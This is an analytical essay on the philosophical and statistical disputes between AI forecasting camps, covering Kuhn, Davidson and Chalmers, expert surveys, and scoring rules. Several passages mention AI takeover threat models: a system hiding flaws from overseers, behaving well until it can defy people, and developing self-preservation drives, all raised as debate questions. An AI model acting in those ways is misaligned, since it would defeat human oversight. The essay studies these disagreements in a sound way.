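They go too far when they claim, in the guide in AI as Normal Technology, that scenario forecasting makes sense only within the rival worldview. They had already written something like a scenario themselves. Part of their essay describes a world with advanced AI in which people spend much of their working lives overseeing machines. Truck drivers, for example, would still inspect vehicles, secure loads and deal with paperwork long after AI had taken over motorway driving. This picture of the future has no date or plot, but readers could check parts of it.

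The record of *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, is better evidence for their caution. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. Social effects have surprised other people too. Few observers expected chatbots to contribute to delusions in some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened when the guide appeared in September 2025.

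One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that detailed scenarios predict AI capabilities more reliably than people's reactions to them. The account in *AI 2027* of how fast AI systems improve depends mostly on predicting capabilities, but both of its endings also depend on predicting what committees, armies and governments will do.

### A central question that the other side hardly asked

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", reasoning that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Recursive self-improvement is the modern version of this idea. Alexander calls it his camp's key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and says they treat it as "something of a sideshow".

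AI as Normal Technology argues that the main obstacles to AI's impact lie outside AI systems. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost, and a better AI model wouldn't remove whatever has prevented its replacement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in its thesis. When interest in the essay surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, they guessed that at least some of it came from people the model had disappointed, and suggested that these readers might not quite understand the thesis.

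Alexander points out that self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to collect experience on real roads, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. He concludes that the speed of learning depends on data efficiency, the amount a learner can get out of each example, and that self-improving AI could become more efficient. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objects in a comment that beginners somehow steer correctly without examples or instruction, perhaps because evolution has already given them the necessary skills. AI might not have that head start. Even if Alexander is right about learning, an AI system would still need permission to direct aircraft.

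Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Narayanan discussed a chart in which Anthropic rated how far it had automated its work. He argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, which in turn is different from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between the tasks. But he wrote that "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could upset the balance between AI's capabilities and human control, and that it would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

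The question of self-improvement now matters to both camps, for different reasons. Alexander's camp expects it to lead to superintelligence, while Narayanan thinks it could weaken human control even without superintelligence. Both camps also need much of the same evidence, and outsiders can't see all of it. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

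### Different standards or different weights?

Kuhn argued in 1962 that rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, as Newton and his critics did over the cause of gravity. The dispute over scenarios looks similar. The fast-takeover camp expects an account of AI's future to include what happens after AI overtakes people, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe that. Recursive self-improvement looked like another example of such a disagreement in 2025, but it is a weaker one now that Kapoor's team is designing tests for it.

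On most kinds of evidence, the camps fit Kuhn's later account better, in which scientists share values but weigh them differently. Both think a test should resemble the work it is meant to predict, and both use forecasters' track records where they exist. Alexander gives more weight to the harm that might come from waiting for better evidence, while Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the harm governments might do by acting on guesses. Two people could accept the same trials of a new medicine and still disagree in this way.

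Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic, writing in the essay that evidence is unlikely to resolve differences in "worldviews and epistemic practices". The 2022 tournament gives them some support, since few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to views about the world that went well beyond AI. But the tournament's questions covered events as distant as 2100, so the participants had little new evidence to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend in the same essay that researchers with opposing worldviews design studies together, which would make little sense if they thought no result could change anyone's mind.

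## Is this incommensurability, or ambiguity that definitions can remove?

To design a study together, researchers from both camps would have to agree on what its terms mean. Careful definitions should be enough for that if words such as "AGI" are only ambiguous, but if the two vocabularies are incommensurable, a definition that suits one camp may make no sense to the other.

The case for incommensurability starts from a group of words with connected meanings. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, count tools as part of human ability, and treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. A reader has to learn these uses together, as a physics student learns "force" together with "mass". Someone in the fast-takeover camp might say that a company could have AGI for months before deploying it. For Narayanan and Kapoor this is close to a contradiction,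 because they see AGI as a state of the world that only deployment could bring about. A follower of Ptolemy had the same trouble with "planets orbit the sun", and under Kuhn's no-overlap principle he could not simply add the new meaning of "planet" to his old one.

Definitions have already produced agreement, which supports the case for ambiguity. Once six authors from both camps had given "strong AGI" a fixed meaning, they agreed about what would follow if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this definition without giving up anything they believed, whereas a chemist who accepted Proust's definition of a compound had to give up a well-supported theory. Ptolemy's followers and Copernicus's followers each used "planet" consistently, but "AGI" has over twenty definitions, so it may lack a settled meaning rather than have two that clash.

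### Davidson's objection and Kuhn's answer

Some philosophers would reject the case for incommensurability before looking at what either camp wrote. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody could have good grounds for thinking that another person's concepts were radically different from their own. He assumed that people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so an alien scheme would come with a language that was largely true but that we could not translate. Alfred Tarski had shown that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the quoted sentence. Davidson concluded that we can't understand what it would mean for a sentence we can't translate to be true, and that we have no way to tell an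 untranslatable language from behaviour that isn't language.

Davidson then considered languages we can translate in part. His example is a companion who sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the rear mast stands in a different place.) The companion may have misjudged where the mast stands, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the more charitable explanation is that he uses the word differently. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. We can't discover what people mean without assuming they are right about most things, so we can find disagreement only against a large background of agreement. He also thinks we have no general principle for deciding whether a remaining difference lies in someone's concepts or in their beliefs.

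The exchange about human limits resembles the case of the yawl. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could reflect a strange belief about evolution or an unusual use of "human ability", and they complained that Alexander had attributed the strange belief to them.

Davidson's argument is strong against the claim that two groups cannot understand each other at all, but neither Kuhn in his later work nor anyone in the AI debate makes that claim. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, replies on Kuhn's behalf that translation fails only locally, and that people may understand a sentence they can't translate.

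Sankey also describes an objection that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1967. Two words can differ in sense and still refer to the same thing, which is enough for claims about that thing to conflict. Hilary Putnam and others later explained how reference could survive a change of theory. On their account, someone first applies a word such as "water" to a sample, and later speakers inherit the word. The word refers to whatever the sample is made of, even if most of what people believe about it is wrong.

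Philip Kitcher refined this idea in 1978. The chemist Joseph Priestley called one of the gases he made "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. The phrase referred to oxygen when he reported how it felt to breathe the gas, but to nothing when he used it only for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air, because phlogiston does not exist. A modern chemist can therefore accept some of Priestley's sentences and reject others without sharing his theory.

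The reply from reference works well for AI that already exists, since both camps can point to GPT-5 and make conflicting claims about it. The reply works much less well for AGI or a takeover, because there is no example to point to. People can pick out a future system only by describing it, and the camps disagree about the description. Sankey notes that even for ordinary kinds, pointing is not enough without some description. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, finds that Kuhn endorsed parts of that theory in several later essays.

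Kuhn's main answer was to distinguish interpreting from translating. According to Melogno (2020), he did this in 1983 to meet the objections of Davidson and Putnam. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he and Feyerabend had denied only that anyone could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. An anthropologist who works out an unknown language by watching its speakers is interpreting, and like Kuhn's historian she may become bilingual without being able to translate everything. So Kuhn could accept Davidson's point that people can always interpret each other to some degree.

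The answer succeeds, but it also makes incommensurability less alarming. If members of each camp can learn to speak as the other does, understanding each other only takes time and effort. Kuhn added that speakers can bring foreign terms into their vocabulary as long as they keep those terms separate from the rest of it. "Strong AGI" seems to be such a term. Both camps can use it in their joint statement, while Narayanan and Kapoor keep their own way of thinking about AGI.

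### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. He begins with William James's puzzle about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel moves to keep the trunk between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

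In Chalmers's test, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence, relevant to the original question, that they understand in the same way but still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. The result depends on the people as well as the word. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size and orbit, which leaves them little to dispute without the word. But a follower of Ptolemy and a follower of Copernicus who gave up the word "planet" would still disagree about whether the earth moves.

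Chalmers also suggests using subscripts to separate a word's meanings. AGI₁ could mean a system able to do virtually any job as well as top humans if everybody let it, and AGI₂ a system that actually outperforms people at most valuable work. The camps can then agree that AGI₁ might exist without AGI₂, and argue about whether a company could build AGI₁ in isolation and how soon AGI₂ would follow.

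| Word | What a definition settles | What is left without the word |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Whether a particular model counts | Can a company build a system that learns new jobs as well as top humans do, without long experience of the outside world? |
| Control | Whether audits and limited permissions count | Would audits, limits and off switches still work on a system much better than its overseers at hiding what it was doing? |
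| Takeover | Whether a slow loss of human influence counts | Would an AI system with aims of its own behave well until people had given it enough power to defy them? |
| Diffusion | How far AI has spread already, on a given measure | Could a few early users, such as AI companies and armies, decide the outcome before other institutions had adapted? |
| Human ability | Whether tools count | How much better could anything forecast elections, or talk people into harming themselves, than trained people with simple tools? |

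All five disputes are therefore partly verbal, but in each the camps still disagree about how the world works or what will happen. The test can also reveal false agreement. Hassabis and Legg gave similar dates for AGI, but banning the word shows that they were predicting different events.

The test distinguishes verbal disputes from real ones, but a real dispute can still be incommensurable, as the example of Ptolemy and Copernicus shows. If a dispute is incommensurable, the question should be hard to rewrite without the banned word, because every substitute would also be in dispute, and defining the substitutes would eventually lead back to the original word.

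Chalmers allows people to repeat the test on the substitutes. In the row on control, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably ask whether the overseers had AI tools. The question could then be whether a team of engineers, using the best AI tools they trust, could find most of the flaws that a system had hidden in a thousand programs. Both camps could understand that question, and an experiment could test it. In the row on AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor might object that a system can't do a job that nobody allows it to do. Adding "if employers and regulators allowed it" meets the objection, though they might think the condition so unrealistic that the answer hardly matters.

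Chalmers makes an exception for very basic words. If a language had only one moral term, such as "good", people who stopped using it might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. None of the five words in the table seems this basic. Still, neither camp has accepted these rewordings.

### Arguments about what a word should mean

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. People often carry on arguing anyway, and they may have good reason to. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call some of these arguments metalinguistic negotiations, in which the speakers appear to be arguing about a fact but are really arguing about how people should use a word. One of their examples is a dispute about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both speakers know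 how fast the horse ran, but they disagree about whether a horse belongs on a list of great athletes, and so about who deserves a certain kind of honour.

"Normal" may be the best example in the AI debate. Narayanan and Kapoor called their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and Alexander called his reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal, and Alexander does not deny that electricity transformed society. They are partly negotiating whether people should respond to AI with the methods that worked for earlier technologies or treat it as an emergency. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a post in the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, quotes Ethan Zuckerman, who accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but worries that "normal" implies AI systems behave in ways we already understand.

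Subscripts don't resolve such a negotiation, because each side wants the ordinary word and its associations. Chalmers accepts that words can matter in this way, and gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. Definitions matter even more when contracts and laws depend on them. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, so the definition of "AGI" affected those rights.

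W. B. Gallie went further in 1956, when he described certain concepts, such as art and democracy, as essentially contested. People use such words to praise a complicated achievement, and reasonable people disagree about which parts of it matter most. One person may think democracy is mainly about elections, and another that it is mainly about equality. Gallie thought both could give good arguments indefinitely, and that the competition might improve the thing they valued. But he counted a concept as essentially contested only if the rivals traced their uses back to an example whose authority they all accepted.

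"AGI" fits this description poorly. People treat it as an achievement, but they don't agree on an example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it because they think human ability depends so much on tools and institutions. "Control" fits better. Nearly everyone wants people to control AI, but they can reasonably disagree about whether people mainly need a final say, an off switch or the power to achieve their own goals. If Gallie's account applies, defining control will help people in a particular discussion but won't end the wider argument. The camps would still not be incommensurable, because people can fully understand a rival's idea of control and think it leaves out what matters most.

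### Is there a paradigm here?

Kuhn's theory of revolutions was about mature sciences, in which researchers share a stock of admired solutions. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such stock, because no society has yet been through the change they are trying to predict. Each camp has a loose equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor often return to the electrification of factories, and *AI 2027* extends trends in computing power and test scores. But electrification is a solved problem in economic history, and a trend line is a way to forecast capabilities, so neither is an accepted solution to the problem of what AI will do to society.

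Kuhn thought that fields without a paradigm, such as the study of light before Newton, consisted of competing schools that each started again from the foundations. The AI debate resembles such a field more than it resembles a scientific revolution. The lack of a paradigm also helps explain why the vocabulary is unsettled, since no shared training has taught everyone to use "AGI" in the same way.

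Both sides wrote the joint statement together in ordinary English, which is further evidence against a deep failure of communication. Kuhn could reply that bilingual people can also write such a statement.

The best evidence for incommensurability is that rereading Alexander's reply did not help Narayanan and Kapoor locate the disagreement, while moderated conversations went better. Kuhn would expect this of people learning a second language, but ordinary ambiguity would have the same effect, because people in a conversation can ask each other what they mean. Knowing whether misunderstandings return after someone has explained them would help distinguish the two explanations.

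One of these ambiguities may have come back. Ten months after Narayanan and Kapoor explained what they meant by human ability, Alexander still wrote about the human level as a point where AI might stop. He may have missed or misunderstood their explanation, or he may have understood it and thought a fixed standard made a better test.

### A survey and eight years of podcasts

If people disagreed about AGI mainly because they defined it differently, giving them all the same definition should bring their views closer together. In a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) told every participant that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning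 conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Of the 111 participants, about two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements. Answers to five of these tended to go together in two groups, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views:

| Statement | View | Share who agreed |
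|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Controllable tool | 37% |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Controllable tool | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

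People who shared a definition of AGI still disagreed about its dangers. But many people did not fit neatly into either of these two patterns of belief. Since 43 per cent thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have believed both.

Field also asked how well participants knew some terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of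 the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Kuhn's account of scientific terms could explain why, since anyone who learns what "instrumental convergence" means also learns a prediction about how advanced AI will behave. But cause could easily run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the terms as part of their job. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. About half the participants expected AI to have drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for the theory behind that prediction, so they could evidently hold the belief without knowing the term.

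Field tested more directly whether reading changes people's opinions. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly changed. A short excerpt can't teach a new vocabulary, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments.

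*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's opinions about AI and broke the reasoning into five kinds of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs.

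For each contradiction, the models looked for its roots, the disagreements that did not depend on any others:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk |
|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 4% |

Two thirds of the roots concerned how things work or what will happen, like the questions left in the table of banned words. Definitions and values mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a genuine relationship. But that sample was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

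The low figure for definitions is weaker evidence than it looks. The guests were not debating each other, so they could not ask each other what they meant. The models also had to classify two guests' claims as incompatible and about the same thing before recording a disagreement. If two guests used "control" differently, the models could easily have recorded this as a disagreement about facts or causes.

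One of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues discuss shows how this might happen. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI through gradual development and countermeasures. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models traced this contradiction to a forecast, a causal claim and a factual claim. But the two conclusions could both be true, because engineers often manage dangers they can't guarantee to prevent forever. LeCun and Yampolskiy probably do disagree about the danger, but part of their dispute may be about how much safety counts as control.

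### A third vocabulary

Neither study was limited to the two camps, and some writers fit neither camp. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They call it a "category error" to think of large models as agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies because these reorganise relationships between people. On this account, a person who uses a chatbot enters into a relationship with the people who wrote its training text.

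Farrell and Shalizi's main technical term is "coarse-graining", a simplified picture of something complicated. Prices and census categories are examples, and so is a language model, which is made from an enormous body of text. Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss helps some people and harms others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI.

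This vocabulary fits neither of Field's two groups of beliefs. In the survey, people who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think we could always turn it off. Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions, but nobody can simply turn off a market.

They also use familiar words in new ways. On control, they ask whether language models will help senior officials in China control junior ones or help the junior ones mislead their superiors. They call AGI "a loose notion in urgent search of an empirical approximation". They share Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in institutions, but Farrell says in his newsletter that their approach starts from different assumptions than either camp's and does not try to reconcile the two camps. A definition that satisfied both camps could therefore still leave out what others think is important.

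Farrell and Shalizi also describe a practical risk of agreeing on words too easily. Branches of the American armed forces use different terminology, which can cause serious failures when they work together. The Department of Defense runs a programme to agree on common terms. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be good at translating between the branches, and think the benefits will probably outweigh the drawbacks. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a translation could hide these until something went wrong. The camps' joint call for ways of controlling AI that work without alignment carries a similar risk, because the signatories expect those controls to keep working for very different lengths of time.

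## What would it take to score the two camps' predictions against each other?

Two people can sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. Two forecasters can also seem to contradict each other when they are talking about different events. Four conditions have to hold before anyone can score the camps' predictions against each other:

- Both camps forecast the same event.
- Both accept the same resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened.
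- Each camp gives a probability.
- The probabilities differ.

The camps have rarely met all four at once. Their joint statement names an event, the arrival of strong AGI, but people could still argue about whether a particular system did virtually everything that top humans can do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe what they see as the median outcome and offer predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their median outcome is a picture of a whole society, so it doesn't imply a probability the way a median date does. Someone whose median date for an event is 2045 gives it an even chance of happening by then. Even finding where the camps' probabilities differ is hard, as the participants in the July 2025 workshop discovered.

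### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is (p − o)², the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Lower scores are better under both rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

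Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and wonders what to say in public. Saying 0.7 gives her the lowest Brier score she can expect, since only the irreducible error is then left. If she says f, her expected logarithmic score is

−0.7 ln f − 0.3 ln(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/f + 0.3/(1 − f), which is zero only at f = 0.7. So she does best on either rule by giving her real opinion. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper.

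Other rules that look sensible don't have this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f, or 0.7 − 0.4f. That is lowest when f is 1, so she should claim to be certain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) compares rules using 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with a set of forecasts made 48 hours ahead, and finds how widely the forecasts should be spread to score best under each rule. The forecasts were overconfident, and under four proper rules they scored best when their spread was widened by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. Under two improper rules they scored best when it was shrunk to 5 and 2 per cent of its original size, which would have made the forecasts almost certain and much worse.

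The camps would also have to choose between proper scoring rules before they started. Waghmare and Ziegel note that these rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose one of ten events happens, and one forecaster gave each event a 1 per cent chance while another gave each 30 per cent. The first forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.130, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.44. The logarithmic rule penalises near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they turn out wrong, and the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that happens. A camp that considers some disaster almost impossible would therefore risk a larger penalty under this rule.

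### Two good forecasts that seemed to conflict

As before, AGI₁ is about what a system could do if everybody let it, and AGI₂ is about whether it actually outperforms people at most valuable work. Suppose Camp A gives a 0.6 chance of AGI by the end of 2030, meaning AGI₁, and Camp B gives a 0.1 chance, meaning AGI₂. A newspaper then reports that the experts are deeply divided.

AGI₁ then arrives in 2029, but at the end of 2030 people still do most valuable work better than AI. Camp A's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and Camp B's is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Both are better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 would have scored, so both forecasts were good even though they seemed to contradict each other. Camp B's lower score doesn't show that it forecasts better, because the camps answered different questions and Camp B's may have been easier.

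Suppose the judge knows only one meaning of "AGI". He sees that AGI₁ has arrived, rules that AGI has happened, and gives Camp B a terrible score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Camp B would have received a nearly perfect score if he had judged its prediction by its own meaning of the word.

The remedy is to ask both camps about both meanings:

| Event by the end of 2030 | Did it happen? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
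|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI₁ | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AGI₂ | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.205** | | **0.13** |

The two camps nearly agreed about what a machine would be able to do. They disagreed about how soon it would change the world of work, and Camp B is ahead because it was right about that. If Camp B had given AGI₁ a probability of only 0.2, it would have scored 0.64 on that row and Camp A would have been ahead. Camp B's original forecast was consistent with either probability for AGI₁.

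### How far an event should move a reader

A reader who wants to know which camp to believe can use the likelihood ratio, the probability one view gave to an observed event divided by the probability the rival view gave it. Bayes's theorem tells the reader to multiply the odds between the two views by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If both views gave an event a probability of 0.7, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same, however important the event is. If one view gave it 0.9 and the other 0.3, and the event happens, the odds shift by a factor of three. A reader who started at 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance that the first view is the right one of the two, should move to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7. The odds then shift by a factor of seven against the first view, a larger shift because its prediction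 was more confident, and the same reader should drop to 1 to 28, or about 3 per cent.

The difference between the two views' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In this example, it is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = ln 3. Gneiting and Raftery point out that I. J. Good noticed this in 1952 and called the quantity the weight of evidence. This comparison applies to forecasts of any kind, so neither camp would need a statistical model.

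Much of what the two camps agree on is useless for scoring their predictions against each other. None of the six signatories of the joint statement would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so that outcome would probably provide little evidence about which side is right.

People can combine several events by multiplying the ratios, but only if each probability takes account of what has already happened. Suppose one camp gives a 0.9 probability that an AI will pass a coding test, the other gives 0.3, and both give the same probabilities for a second coding test. Multiplying the two ratios of three gives nine. But a system that passes one test will usually pass the other, so after the first pass both camps might give the second 0.95. The second pass then adds no evidence for either camp, and the combined ratio is three. AI often improves on many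 tests together, so results from ten benchmarks may provide little more evidence than a result from one.

### Precise questions and relevant ones

Defining an event more exactly can make it less relevant to what people wanted to know. In December 2016, Anthony asked Metaculus users to forecast the result of an exam (*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, 2016). *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a play-money market on Manifold, quotes the rules. Three interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam lasts two hours, and the interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult other people. Someone with no stake in the result marks the answers without knowing whose they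 are.

In late November 2025 the Metaculus forecast on Anthony's question was 96 per cent, with about 2,800 forecasters. In 2024 it had been 98 per cent, with about half as many. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the question because exams are a poor guide to AI's impact. Another reason to object is that they don't deny AI is good at exams. If both camps put the chance of a pass near 96 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and a pass would barely change the odds between them.

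Precise rules can also fail in practice. Somebody has to organise this exam, and perhaps nobody will. On the Manifold market, traders put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 74 per cent. If no system has passed and nobody runs the exam in 2029, the market's creator will settle the bets by estimating how likely an existing system would be to pass, so the result would depend on one person's opinion. The rules have also become outdated since 2016, because search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. The creator had to add that students may use such a search engine, but that the organisers should try to hide those answers.

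Small details in a market's rules can favour one camp. Another market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses the test by Hendrycks and colleagues and counts only systems available to customers outside the company that built them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, so under this rule AGI could be counted late or not at all. Someone who thinks benefits and risks come from deployment would object less to the rule.

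Looser questions are more relevant but harder to settle. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the first system to meet another Metaculus definition will deserve the name, and its author will decide by whether they feel comfortable calling it AGI. Metaculus had to annul a question about when an AI program would be better than people at making forecasts on the site. That question was close to one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions, but nobody can now score the forecast at the time, which was August 2032.

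A panel of judges could help with this trade-off. Each camp could name one judge, and those two could choose a third. The panel could then rule on a broad question, such as whether AI does most of the work of running a typical hospital. The camps would give up some precision, but they would know in advance who would decide.

### Conditional questions and bets

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. The joint statement's signatories already agree that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within a decade, so asking about that would not distinguish their views. A more useful question would be how likely AGI₂ is to follow within three years of AGI₁. Someone who thinks AGI₁ is a long way off can still answer, and the camps would probably give very different numbers.

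Conditional questions would also suit Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that the future depends on human choices. They could give one forecast for 2035 if governments require audits of AI systems and another if governments don't.

The drawback of conditional forecasts is that they can't be scored if the condition isn't met. In Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 forecasters estimated the chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050. They put it at 30 per cent if a machine has passed the parity test by 2040, and 15 per cent if none has. Because a pass is so likely, the 15 per cent forecast will probably never be scored. Betting markets have the added practical problem that organisers have to refund everyone's money when the condition isn't met (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

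Alexander also warns that conditional forecasts don't reveal causes. If voters elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, a bad economy afterwards doesn't show that the Democrats damaged it. Similarly, if governments required AI audits because accidents had become common, forecasters would be right to expect more accidents with audits than without them, even if the audits prevented some. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying how well AI systems can forecast causes. They use the strategy game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game and change only one thing, which nobody can do with a country's AI policy.

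Bets help because two people must agree on the event, the rules and the judge before they stake any money. They must also disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. The first stakes £60 that it will happen, the second stakes £40 that it won't, and the winner takes the £100. Each expects to gain £30, the first because 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 and the second because 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30. If both had given the event a probability of 0.7, no stakes could have made the bet attractive to both.

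Bets work badly for the outcome the fast-takeover camp fears most, because nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. To get round this, the sceptic can pay at the start, and the other person repays a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date. A bet is also cruder than a score, because someone who gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.9 wins the same £40 as someone who gave it 0.65.

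### Indicators that both sides accept in advance

The camps could also work together to identify events that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A "concerned" group of experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Together, the groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their beliefs as much as possible on average.

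The size of that gap shows how much evidence such questions would have to supply to close it. In odds, the concerned group was at 1 to 4 and the sceptical group at about 1 to 832. Raising the sceptics to the concerned group's 20 per cent would take evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. One ordinary event can hardly provide that, but about five unrelated events could, if each were three times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one.

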